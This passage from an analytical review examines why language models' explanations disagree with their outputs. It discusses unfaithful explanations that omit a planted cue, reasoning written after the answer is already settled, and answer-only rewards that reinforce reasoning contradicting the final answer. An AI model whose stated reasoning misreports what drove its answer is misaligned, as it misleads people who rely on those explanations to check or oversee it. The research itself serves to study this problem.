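*Comprehension Without Competence*, by Zhang, explains failures of this kind very differently. Its main example is whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger because "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which supports the opposite answer. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. But when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, using the same two numbers as its example, and concluded that 9.90 was larger. GPT-4o made the same mistake and defended it by citing software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

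Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to three features of transformers:

- Representation: each token starts as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that training has averaged over every context in which the token appears. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words like "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with words like "number" and "decimal".
- Computation: feed-forward networks can't carry out exact operations, so they store patterns instead.
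- Training: a model learns to predict descriptions of a method and worked sums as unrelated pieces of text, and nothing in training makes the description guide the sum.

The evidence for separate pathways comes from 250 arithmetic problems, each written three ways, as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation and a sentence about an everyday situation. Zhang recorded LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations of these texts and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. The instructions formed clusters well away from the equations, while the everyday sentences lay closer to the equations.

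A t-SNE plot keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the gaps between its clusters can mislead. Zhang acknowledges this limitation and also measured the distances between the clusters' averages without squeezing them, which gave a similar pattern. The texts are a bigger problem. The instructions were prose about a method, while the equations and everyday sentences all contained a finished calculation, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it had a single store of knowledge. As a simplified picture, suppose that each representation is a sum of two parts:

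$$h \approx f_{\text{form}} + o_{\text{operation}}$$

The instruction and the equation for 56 × 76 could share the same $o_{\text{operation}}$ but still lie far apart because $f_{\text{form}}$ differs. To find out whether they do, Zhang would have had to change the shared part and check whether both the explanation and the calculation changed. The model also wasn't calculating in this test, since the texts already contained the results.

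Zhang also makes the stronger claim that the architecture makes reliable calculation impossible without outside help. One argument is that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and that a transformer is limited to this class when it answers without intermediate steps. However, multiplication of whole numbers is known to be in TC⁰, and comparing two decimals is easier still. Another argument is that feed-forward networks can only approximate a product. But a model outputs one of a finite set of tokens, so an approximation is good enough whenever it gives the right token the highest score. Training may still rarely find such solutions, but that would be a limit of training rather than of the architecture.

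Zhang also found that the model's internal state became steadily more similar to its final state with each layer, and took this as direct evidence of pattern fitting. But each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so later states would tend to resemble the final one whether the model was recalling a pattern or following an algorithm.

These internal measurements come from a model released in 2023. Zhang limits the analysis to models that don't write out their reasoning, and says reasoning models work around the problem instead of solving it. But the workaround is very effective. In Fan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highly on competition maths, which required carrying out many operations correctly in a row, so written steps can guide execution. It remains open whether answers given without written steps use the same knowledge as explanations. Zhang predicts that the separation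 will persist in reasoning models, but the paper doesn't test this.

The 0.21 in the decimal example may come from a slip in the procedure that Claude explained so well. Subtracting column by column gives exactly 0.21 if you borrow one from the units and forget to deduct it, although a single match could easily be a coincidence.

### Following a known cause into the explanation

Planted cues allow a more direct test because the researcher already knows one cause of the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) began each multiple-choice question with a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a particular wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, this made three small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

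An explanation may depend internally on the expert's opinion even if it doesn't mention the expert. To test this, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, altered what the model had stored about the cue, and measured whether the first word of the explanation became more or less likely to differ. Each experiment included a control that removed the cue's identity but otherwise kept the procedure as similar as possible.

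In one experiment, patching activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage changed the explanation's word probabilities, but most of the effect evidently came from inserting foreign activity of any kind. The patch moved the probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, and activity from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189. With better-matched texts, the difference that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Without these controls, the first result would have looked like evidence of a link between the two stages.

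In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the model's internal space that encoded which option the expert had named. The directions predicted the differences between cues almost perfectly on new questions ($R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect). In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing this direction changed the explanation's word probabilities more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry did, but the change was only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the original one, above the 50% limit set in advance.

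A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass on one measure. But the edit to its cue direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit to the random direction, so the size of the edit could explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that none of this establishes a link between the cue's role in the answer and its role in the explanation, but doesn't claim there is none. This caution is right, because the test could easily have missed a link. The method chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read. In two of the models this was layer 2 or 3, before much processing of the cue had taken place. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so a model could use it again when explaining, without relying on anything left over from answering. Finally, changing the cue while keeping the answer fixed changed both which option the expert named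 and whether the expert agreed with the answer.

As the result for the scrambled labels illustrates, a probe or a plot can show that a model contains some information, but only an intervention with a good control can show that an explanation depends on that information.

### When the answer is settled

A model may also settle on its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if it were the final state. At the end of each written step, they checked whether the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, which they took as a sign that the model had committed to that answer. They compared this with whether the text had already stated the answer.

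Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two signals matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The match rate depended more on the problems than on the model. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on one logic test and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the software detected, the internal signal was already stable while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps lowered the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points.

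A probability of 0.3 is a weak commitment, though. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is only guessing could give the correct one a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but a model that only slightly favours the right answer can pass all of them. Their measure also tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles early on a wrong one, neither signal appears, and the steps can count as matching.

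If the broad result holds, putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it helped to produce the answer. A model can settle on an answer early and then write the remaining steps to fit it, which makes it easy for the explanation and answer to agree. They would then share an internal representation of only the conclusion, whereas integrated understanding requires them to share the knowledge that leads to it. The same process could also produce a wrong answer after a correct chain of reasoning, if the model wrote every step correctly but returned to an answer it had settled on earlier.

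The written reasoning still matters. Li and colleagues found that chains of thought tended to improve accuracy most where the two signals matched least. The early steps may account for most of the improvement, with later ones adding little.

### Many mechanisms behind one output

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that models typically have many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some not, rather than the one or two stores of knowledge considered so far. They compare a model to a jury that deliberates in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which stands for the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others just judge witnesses by their manner. No one is in charge, but the jury still has to return a single verdict.

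On this view, a model may reach a correct answer through a combination of shortcuts, or give a wrong one despite having a sound procedure, because other mechanisms overrode it. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well elsewhere, since different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the performance. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something when it has sound circuitry for it, and that circuitry is activated reliably and in the right cases and controls the output.

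This describes GPT-4o's failure with the rhyming poem more precisely. The model had the knowledge to reject its own rhyme, but that knowledge evidently didn't control the word it put in the blank. The failure would still count against its understanding, but the remedy would be to give that knowledge more control over the model's output, not to teach the model about rhyme.

One objection is that human minds also consist of many parts. Queloz and Beckmann accept this but reply that people's abilities occur together reliably enough for the usual inference to work. Researchers could measure how reliably they do. The proposal is also difficult to apply. To show that sound circuitry controlled an answer, a researcher has to trace and test that circuitry, which was hard even for a single fact in a small model in the experiments on planted cues.

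### What an explanation should report

These findings bear on a dispute about whether a model's account of its own answer counts as an explanation. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that it doesn't, because the account is more generated text and nothing requires the model to examine the computation behind its answer. Sarkar calls such an account an "exoplanation", a statement that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes. In one of Sarkar's examples, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT had made the case up, but it replied, with no better source than it had for the original citation, that the case was real and was in legal databases.

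Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees a connection, but "cannot" is too strong. If the model explains its answer in the same conversation, its attention heads can read internal states from the positions where it produced the answer. Some information about the process is therefore available in principle, but whether the model uses it has to be tested. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms.

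Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the standard behind the criticism. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer correct, not a list of activations. People don't report the activity of their neurons either. Claude's account of 36 + 59 is a good explanation in this sense, because carrying the one shows why the answer is 95, and anyone can check it.

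The two positions differ less than they seem to. Sarkar accepts that people rarely explain themselves in terms of mechanisms, and that a model's justifications can help users evaluate its output if users don't mistake those justifications for reports of how the model works. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, similarly argue that such explanations can help people make decisions even when their faithfulness is doubtful.

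The kind of explanation someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. A person checking a sum needs a valid justification, but a person who wants to know whether the model will get longer sums right, or whether an expert's opinion swayed it, needs a faithful report. A sound argument for the answer may hide that information. A mismatch between the explanation and the answer is a defect for both people. When Claude argued that 9.11 was the larger number because 90 is greater than 11, its reason failed as a justification, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

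## Training models to make explanation and output agree

Researchers have also tried to remove mismatches through training. A model whose explanations and outputs agree more often after training might have learned to use the same knowledge for both, or it might only have learned to make the two texts match. Most of these experiments used small models from 2023 to 2025, and none trained a leading model of 2026.

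### Fine-tuning on answers the model accepts

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this training. It reports that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper calls the first question a generator query and the second a validator query, and defines *generator-validator consistency* as the share of cases in which the two responses agree. Like the incoherence test, this measure relies on the model's judgement of its own output.

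To keep a model from getting a perfect score by approving everything, Li and colleagues asked it for a deliberately wrong answer about half the time in some tasks. In others, it had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 59.9%.

They then trained Alpaca to be more consistent, without using an answer key:

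1. The model answers a set of questions and judges each answer in a separate query.
2. The researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the verdict disagree.
3. They fine-tune the model on the remaining answers and verdicts.
4. They collect new pairs from the improved model and repeat the process.

This can make a model more accurate because two independent checks are more reliable than one. Suppose its answers are right 70% of the time and its verdicts 80% of the time. Among the answers it approves, the share that are right is

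$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90$$

The filter doesn't catch errors that both queries share, such as a belief in 5-8-5 haikus, and the training would reinforce them.

Three rounds of training raised Alpaca's average consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure is higher than 59.9% because the model reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered pairs left consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement depended on the filter. Consistency also improved on material outside the training set, from 65.9% to 87.1% for new writing styles and from 71.4% to 86.1% for a different collection of factual questions.

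The effect on accuracy was mixed. In one task, the model had to change exactly one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total.

| Training | Consistency | Right answers | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Round 1 | 82.4% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| Round 2 | 96.9% | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| Round 3 | 97.0% | 47.5% | 96.3% |

Li and colleagues write that the later rounds kept the first round's gains, but here the third round lost most of them. The last row is also puzzling, because the model's verdicts should be poor if it almost always approves the answers it means to be correct and more than half of those are wrong. One possible explanation is that the validator query checks only whether the new sum is correct, not whether the model changed just one number. The model could then have learned to write correct sums that break the one-number rule,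 which would pass the check but still count as wrong answers.

### Comparing whole rankings of answers

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model rejecting its own answer. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave "fruit" as its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. A yes/no check of the model's own answer can miss disagreements about other possible answers, so the paper measures the correlation, over many questions and candidate answers, between how likely the model is to produce an answer and how strongly it favours "Yes" when asked whether that answer is right.

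RankAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to favour "Yes" more strongly for the answer it was more likely to produce. On a task about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, this raised the correlation between Gemma's likelihood of producing an answer and its preference for "Yes" from 0.76 to 0.94. The correlation still rose from 0.76 to 0.93 when the training and test sets had no words in common. With the least favourable of three new prompt wordings, it rose from 0.54 to 0.77.

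Transfer to other tasks was much less reliable. Training on categories improved the correlation for synonyms by 0.13, but training Gemma on trivia questions lowered the correlation for categories by 0.20. Training on trivia also made Gemma's answers to trivia questions worse. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.53 to 0.10. Rodriguez and colleagues found little such decline in their two Llama models.

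Producing and judging can also come to agree without training aimed at agreement. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. This gap tended to close with more exposure, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept it throughout. Such a gap may therefore mean that a model has seen a fact too few times, rather than that it will always store the two skills separately.

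### Rewards for the final answer alone

Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. Often a program checks only the final answer. In GRPO, a common method, each attempt's reward $r_i$ is compared with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

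Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and two give the right answer, B. The reasoning in one supports B, while the reasoning in the other supports C. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both correct attempts get the same advantage, $A_i = 1$, and training reinforces both equally, including the reasoning for C. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a real case in which a model derives X = −11, gives 10 as its final answer and receives the full reward.

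This reward neither directly encourages nor directly discourages agreement between reasoning and answer. If a model can solve a problem only by working through it, rewarding right answers should also favour reasoning that leads to them. The two may disagree when the model can reach the answer another way, such as through a visual shortcut or a lucky guess among a few options.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch videos of everyday activities and choose the next action. In one case, its reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with a club. Answer-only training raised accuracy on the hardest questions from 31.3% to 46.7%. After this training, a GPT-4.1 judge found that the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. The paper is often cited for a fall in agreement between reasoning and answers,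 but Chen and colleagues don't give the rate before training, so this figure alone doesn't establish a fall.

Jia and colleagues provide the missing comparison, using the same model on a different set of visual problems. During answer-only training, the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Accuracy rose from 49.0% in the original model to 53.6% at the end of training, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the net gain in accuracy therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning did not support.

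Similar problems appear outside vision. *CLARity* (2025) found models that chose one option in their reasoning about exam questions and then answered with an unrelated one. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model wrote that something "rings three times" but answered 2.

Text-only maths may be an exception. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that valid reasoning and correct answers very rarely occurred without each other on competition maths, because invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when there are so many possible answers. The paper compared correctness rather than agreement, but the result fits the idea that shortcuts cause the problem.

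Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *CORA* that when the reasoning and the answer differed in the vision models they trained, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. This is the reverse of a potemkin, where a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. It also fits the evidence that models can settle on an answer before they finish writing their reasoning.

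### Adding a reward for agreement

The obvious remedy is to reward agreement as well as right answers. Chen and colleagues gave the question and the reasoning to a slowly updated copy of the model and measured how much probability it assigned to the answer. Among attempts with right answers, those with a probability above the group's average minus a small margin got a bonus.

With this bonus, agreement rose from 57.9% to 82.4% and accuracy on the hardest questions from 46.7% to 53.4%. However, Chen and colleagues also removed a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Removing the penalty alone gave 70.0% agreement and 51.3% accuracy, so the bonus itself accounts for about half of the gain in agreement and 2.1 of the 6.7 points of accuracy, or about 28 of the 1,321 hardest questions. Another version, which had the copy write its own answer from the reasoning,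 reached the highest agreement (86.4%) but only 49.4% accuracy.

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, used a language model to judge agreement directly, in the sense used here. They told the judge to ignore whether the reasoning is true, so a response that concludes in its reasoning that 1 + 1 = 3 and then answers 3 is consistent.

Correctness enters elsewhere in the reward:

$$R = 0.9 \times J \times T \times A + 0.1 \times F$$

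$J$ is 1 if the model correctly judged whether the question needed reasoning, $A$ is 1 if the answer is right, and $F$ scores the format. $T$ is the average of three yes/no scores for the reasoning: sound logic, accurate facts and agreement with the answer. A wrong answer that follows from wrong reasoning therefore earns at most 0.1. A right answer that fails only the agreement check still earns $0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 = 0.7$, although Shu and colleagues say the design makes it impossible to earn rewards through shortcuts.

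Reported agreement was near-perfect with this reward but collapsed late in training with an answer-only reward. Accuracy on four reasoning tests was 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than with the answer-only reward. The gains come from the reward's three scores together, and there is little sign that agreement in particular improved accuracy. Raising its weight from a third to a half changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points on any of three tests.

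Cao and colleagues tested whether agreement carries over to new problems. During training, they rewarded agreement using a small classifier trained on GPT-5's judgements. They then tested the models on a kind of visual puzzle that was not in their training. The table compares training with this reward to answer-only training.

| Model | Mismatch, answer only | Mismatch, with agreement reward | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with agreement reward |
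|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 96.6% | 99.1% | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.5% | 5.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.5% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 2.5% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

The smallest model's extreme figures probably come from missing reasoning, because Cao and colleagues also counted responses with no clear conclusion in their reasoning as mismatches. In the two 7B models, agreement clearly transferred, but accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended with 2.5% mismatches and 31.8% correct answers, so its reasoning must have agreed with a wrong answer in roughly two-thirds of its responses.

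### Agreement as evidence after training

A model rewarded when its explanation and output agree can earn that reward by deriving the answer from its reasoning, by choosing an answer first and writing reasoning to fit, or by copying the conclusion from the last line of its reasoning. A judge that reads only the text can't reliably tell these apart, and training reinforces all of them.

This makes agreement weaker evidence of integrated understanding. Suppose that, before training, a model with integrated understanding agrees with itself 95% of the time and a model with superficial understanding 60% of the time. Ten agreements in a row then favour integrated understanding by

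$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^{10} \approx 99$$

to 1. If training raises the rates to 98% and 95%, the same ten agreements favour it by only $(0.98/0.95)^{10} \approx 1.4$ to 1. The figures are invented, but any training that teaches superficial models to agree will have this effect. The trained model may still have gained understanding, but its agreement is no longer a good way to find out.

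Stronger evidence would have to come from tests that a model can't pass just by matching its output to the text of its explanation. Testing on new concepts helps, but the puzzle results show that a habit of matching can carry over to new problems. Changing the format is a somewhat harder test. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) keeps the model's reasoning but shuffles the answer options, which exposes a model that has only learned to favour a letter. A model that copies the conclusion of its reasoning will still pass, because the reasoning is included in the prompt.

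The model can't copy its earlier explanation if the output is requested in a separate conversation. The experiments on generator-validator consistency and RankAlign come closest, since they use separate queries and found some transfer to new words, styles and prompts. But they compare short answers or rewritten text with the model's verdicts on them, not explanations with outputs, and the second query contains the answer to be judged. RankAlign also trains the model to say "Yes" to answers it would be likely to produce, and the model can learn to do this whether or not those answers are true.

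No published study seems to have trained a model to make its explanations and outputs agree, then tested it on new concepts by asking for the explanation and the output in separate conversations. *GRPO-CARE* reports only accuracy on six other video benchmarks. The experiment looks feasible, because *The Future of Facts* shows that researchers can teach models invented facts and control how often they see them. Researchers could teach a model several invented verse forms, reward it for agreement on half of them, and test the other half in separate conversations, with the poem sometimes in plain text and sometimes in a JSON field. A copy trained on the same documents without the agreement reward would show how much of any agreement came from the documents alone. If the documents also gave one form a peculiar rule, researchers could check whether both the model's definition and its poems included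 that rule.

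## Whether a mismatch shows shallow understanding

People who take a mismatch as a sign of shallow understanding rely on an argument that they rarely write out. In full, it has three premises:

1. Understanding a concept means having one body of knowledge about it.
2. This knowledge guides both explaining the concept and using it, so anyone who has it will explain and use the concept in agreement.
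3. The model's explanation and its output disagree.

The conclusion is that the model doesn't understand the concept, or understands it only superficially. This follows if all three premises are true, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. (Mancoridis and colleagues need a further premise for their own version, that people misunderstand concepts in only a few structured ways.)

The mismatch is often clear without a judge model. For example, "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out". Published mismatch rates are less certain, because they can include unfinished responses, misread answers and correct grids in the wrong notation. Removing these errors would lower the rates, but probably not to zero, so the argument that a mismatch shows shallow understanding depends mostly on its assumptions about understanding.

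### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true from knowing *how* to do something. He rejected the idea that intelligent action comes from the same knowledge as explanation. One of his examples is a wit who makes good jokes but can't state any rules for making them. Ryle also argued that a skill can't consist of consulting a rule before each act. People can consult rules badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't apply, so consulting a rule is itself a skill and would require consulting another rule first, and so on without end.

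People with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage, are a more extreme case. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) cites the finding that people with aphasia can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking, so their inability to explain a puzzle isn't evidence that they don't understand it.

If Ryle is right, a mismatch shows that a model lacks one kind of knowledge, not that it lacks understanding in general. The witty person in Ryle's example and people with aphasia can do things they can't explain. GPT-4o did the reverse when it explained a rhyme scheme and then failed to use it. Ryle judged intelligence mainly by what people do, so a model that can only recite a rule would still do badly by his standard.

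A weaker version of the premise is also defensible. Understanding may not require a single store of knowledge, as long as the knowledge behind an explanation reliably influences what the person or model does. Most people would expect this of someone who claims to understand what ABAB means.

### When people contradict themselves

The assumption that knowledge guides both explaining and doing is partly a claim about people, and psychologists have found several exceptions. One comes from children learning about quantity. An experimenter pours water from a tall glass into a wide dish and asks whether the amount has changed. Young children often think it has.

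In a 1986 study by Church and Goldin-Meadow, children aged 5 to 8 did a series of these tasks and explained each answer. Their gestures didn't always match their words. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes a girl who said "the dish is lower than the glass" while her hands showed width, with a wide C shape near the dish and a narrower one near the glass.

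The children then received instruction. Those who had produced many mismatches were more likely to benefit, as measured by whether they gave a correct reason they had not given before. A later study found the same pattern in children aged 9 and 10 who at first could not solve problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. In *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992) report the results of a test on new kinds of problem after training. Among children whose gestures and speech had disagreed in at least half of their explanations, 62% passed (8 of 13), compared with 25% of the others (6 of 24).

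Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argue that a child's speech and gesture mismatch when the child has two ideas about a problem active at once. In their account, children typically start with one wrong idea, which they express both ways, then go through a period of mismatch and end with one correct idea. If so, a child whose speech and gesture mismatch is further along than one who is consistently wrong.

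The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. When Perry and colleagues left out explanations without gestures, the pass rates were 53% and 38%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Part of the change comes from seven children who never gestured. The totals imply that none of them passed, so some of the original effect may come from whether children gestured at all. A study of 15-year-olds that left out explanations without gestures found no link between mismatch and learning. Perry and colleagues defend including these explanations because speech alone expresses only one idea. This is reasonable given their theory, but the result depends on that choice.

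Children's mismatches also differ from those of language models. Speech and gesture are both ways of explaining, so neither is a structured output. The children who benefited from the lessons had not yet mastered the concept, so the studies suggest that a mismatch can be a sign of partial understanding. They don't show that it is compatible with full understanding. Children keep learning, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, so a model's mismatch need not mean that it is about to improve. The closest parallel is in training, where models in *The Future of Facts* learned to verify new facts before they could produce them.

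People's gestures sometimes show sounder reasoning than their spoken explanations. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* describes a child who looks at two rows with the same number of checkers, one of them spread out. He says that the spread-out row has more because "you moved them", but he points to the checkers in matching pairs, one from each row.

### Zips and stockings

Adults can also do many things that they can't explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil of how well people think they understand everyday objects. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then explained four of them step by step in writing, answered a question about how each one works and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The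 drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing what happens inside it. Someone who zips up a coat every day may feel that she understands zips, and in Ryle's sense of knowing how, she does. The study is good evidence that using and explaining can draw on different knowledge. But it doesn't rebut the charge that the models on the potemkin benchmark had shallow understanding, because they could explain concepts correctly but often failed to use them.

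In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, retold in *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

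The shoppers' explanations in this study were unfaithful, but they matched the shoppers' choices, because praising a pair's quality agrees with choosing it. The study is therefore closer to the experiments with planted cues than to cases of mismatch, although critics of the argument from mismatch sometimes cite it as evidence that people are no better than models.

Researchers also dispute the details. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred the middle item to the one on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

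The rhyme example is so strange because the model defines a simple concept correctly and then fails to use it a moment later, and people didn't do this in any of these studies. People's knowledge doesn't always guide their explanations and actions equally, but these studies don't establish whether this happens in the same way, or nearly as often, as in language models.

### Missing knowledge, lapses and degrees

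Mancoridis and colleagues, and Zhang in the split-brain thesis, favour the view that models learn separately to explain and to act. This view is most convincing when failures persist under good conditions, as DeepSeek-R1's did in game theory even though it reasoned before answering. It also explains why a model can produce a definition so easily when the definition helps it so little.

The main alternative is that the model has the knowledge but sometimes fails to apply it. Linguists similarly distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Claude's errors after correct reasoning in the logic test fit this description well.

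Van Dijk and colleagues point out that people judge each other's lapses much more leniently than those of language models. Even the wording of a question can affect how well children do on a test of understanding other people's beliefs. A child or a model may therefore fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure.

This defence can be used to excuse any failure. Someone could claim that a model that has never written a correct haiku knows how to write one but makes a mistake every time. Anyone using the defence therefore needs independent evidence of competence, such as success on the same task under slightly different conditions. They also have to name a cause that fits the error. Having no room to write out the steps is a good explanation for a wrong answer to a long multiplication, but a poor one for failing to give a valid length for the third side of a triangle with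 sides of 7 and 2.

To get this evidence, Van Dijk and colleagues suggest asking each question several times with some randomness, rewording it, and recording how confident the model is. A model that gives a wrong answer with 51% confidence might well give the right one on the next attempt. If it is 99% confident in the same wrong answer, a misconception is more likely than a slip.

They also argue that the ability to think is a matter of degree. Someone may be excellent at logic and terrible at composing music, and nobody concludes that this person can't think. They think people attribute understanding to others because doing so helps predict others' behavior without tracing the complicated processes underneath. By this standard, "GPT-4o understands rhyme schemes" is partly right. Someone who believed this would correctly expect the model to define ABAB and reject a bad rhyme, but wouldn't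 expect it to choose "soft".

Treating understanding as a matter of degree is probably the most practical approach, but it can hide an important difference. Suppose two models each use a concept correctly 70% of the time. The first applies a single rule inconsistently, while the second has memorised answers to the most common cases. Their degrees of understanding look the same, but on unusual cases the first model should still get about 70% right, while the second will do much worse.

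### Should understanding survive a change of form?

Format experiments suggest that some models fail because of how they have to answer. A critic can reply that these failures still count against a model's understanding, because someone who grasps a meaning should recognise it in any form. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) develop this idea in *Separating form and meaning*. For example, you expect a colleague who is fluent in French and English to give the same answer in either language when asked whether a statement is true.

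In one study, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model answered each question in one language, translated the question, and then answered its own translation in a separate request. It gave the same answer in 63% to 86% of cases, depending on the task and the languages. When it answered the same English question twice, its answers matched in 98% to 99% of cases, so random variation explains very little of the inconsistency.

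Bad translations don't seem to explain the mismatches either. Native speakers found the translated instructions appropriate apart from slight deviations, and translation quality barely predicted whether the two answers would match (the correlation was never above 0.09). Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of a task depended on the language.

Their results also suggest that the model used some of the same knowledge in both languages. In one task, GPT-3.5 compared pairs of sentences in English and then in German. In German, it misjudged 11% of the pairs it had judged correctly in English and 67% of the pairs it had misjudged in English. If its abilities in the two languages had been unrelated, these figures should have been about the same.

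However, some of the shared errors may come from a shared shortcut. The test's designers made many of the pairs by swapping words, so that the sentences look alike but differ in meaning. A model that says "same" whenever two sentences contain the same words will make the same mistake in any language. Its knowledge would be integrated in the sense that it applies one rule in every language, but the rule would be a poor one.

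The strength of the critic's reply depends on whether the new form makes the task harder. Someone who can divide 84 by 7 may struggle to divide LXXXIV by VII, because the usual method doesn't work with Roman numerals. This doesn't show that she fails to understand division. A harder form can't explain the mismatch in the colleague's answers, because she is fluent in both languages and the question is no harder in either.

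By this argument, small models that lose accuracy when they put their reasoning and answer in a short JSON record have a real weakness, because the record leaves room for the reasoning and adds only a little notation. The argument is much less convincing when a format allows only an answer and the problem needs several steps. Even then, knowledge that a model can use in only one form is less useful than knowledge it can use in many. For example, on the task with three possible answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 48% in German but 65% after it had translated the questions and instructions into English.

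### How much a single mismatch should count

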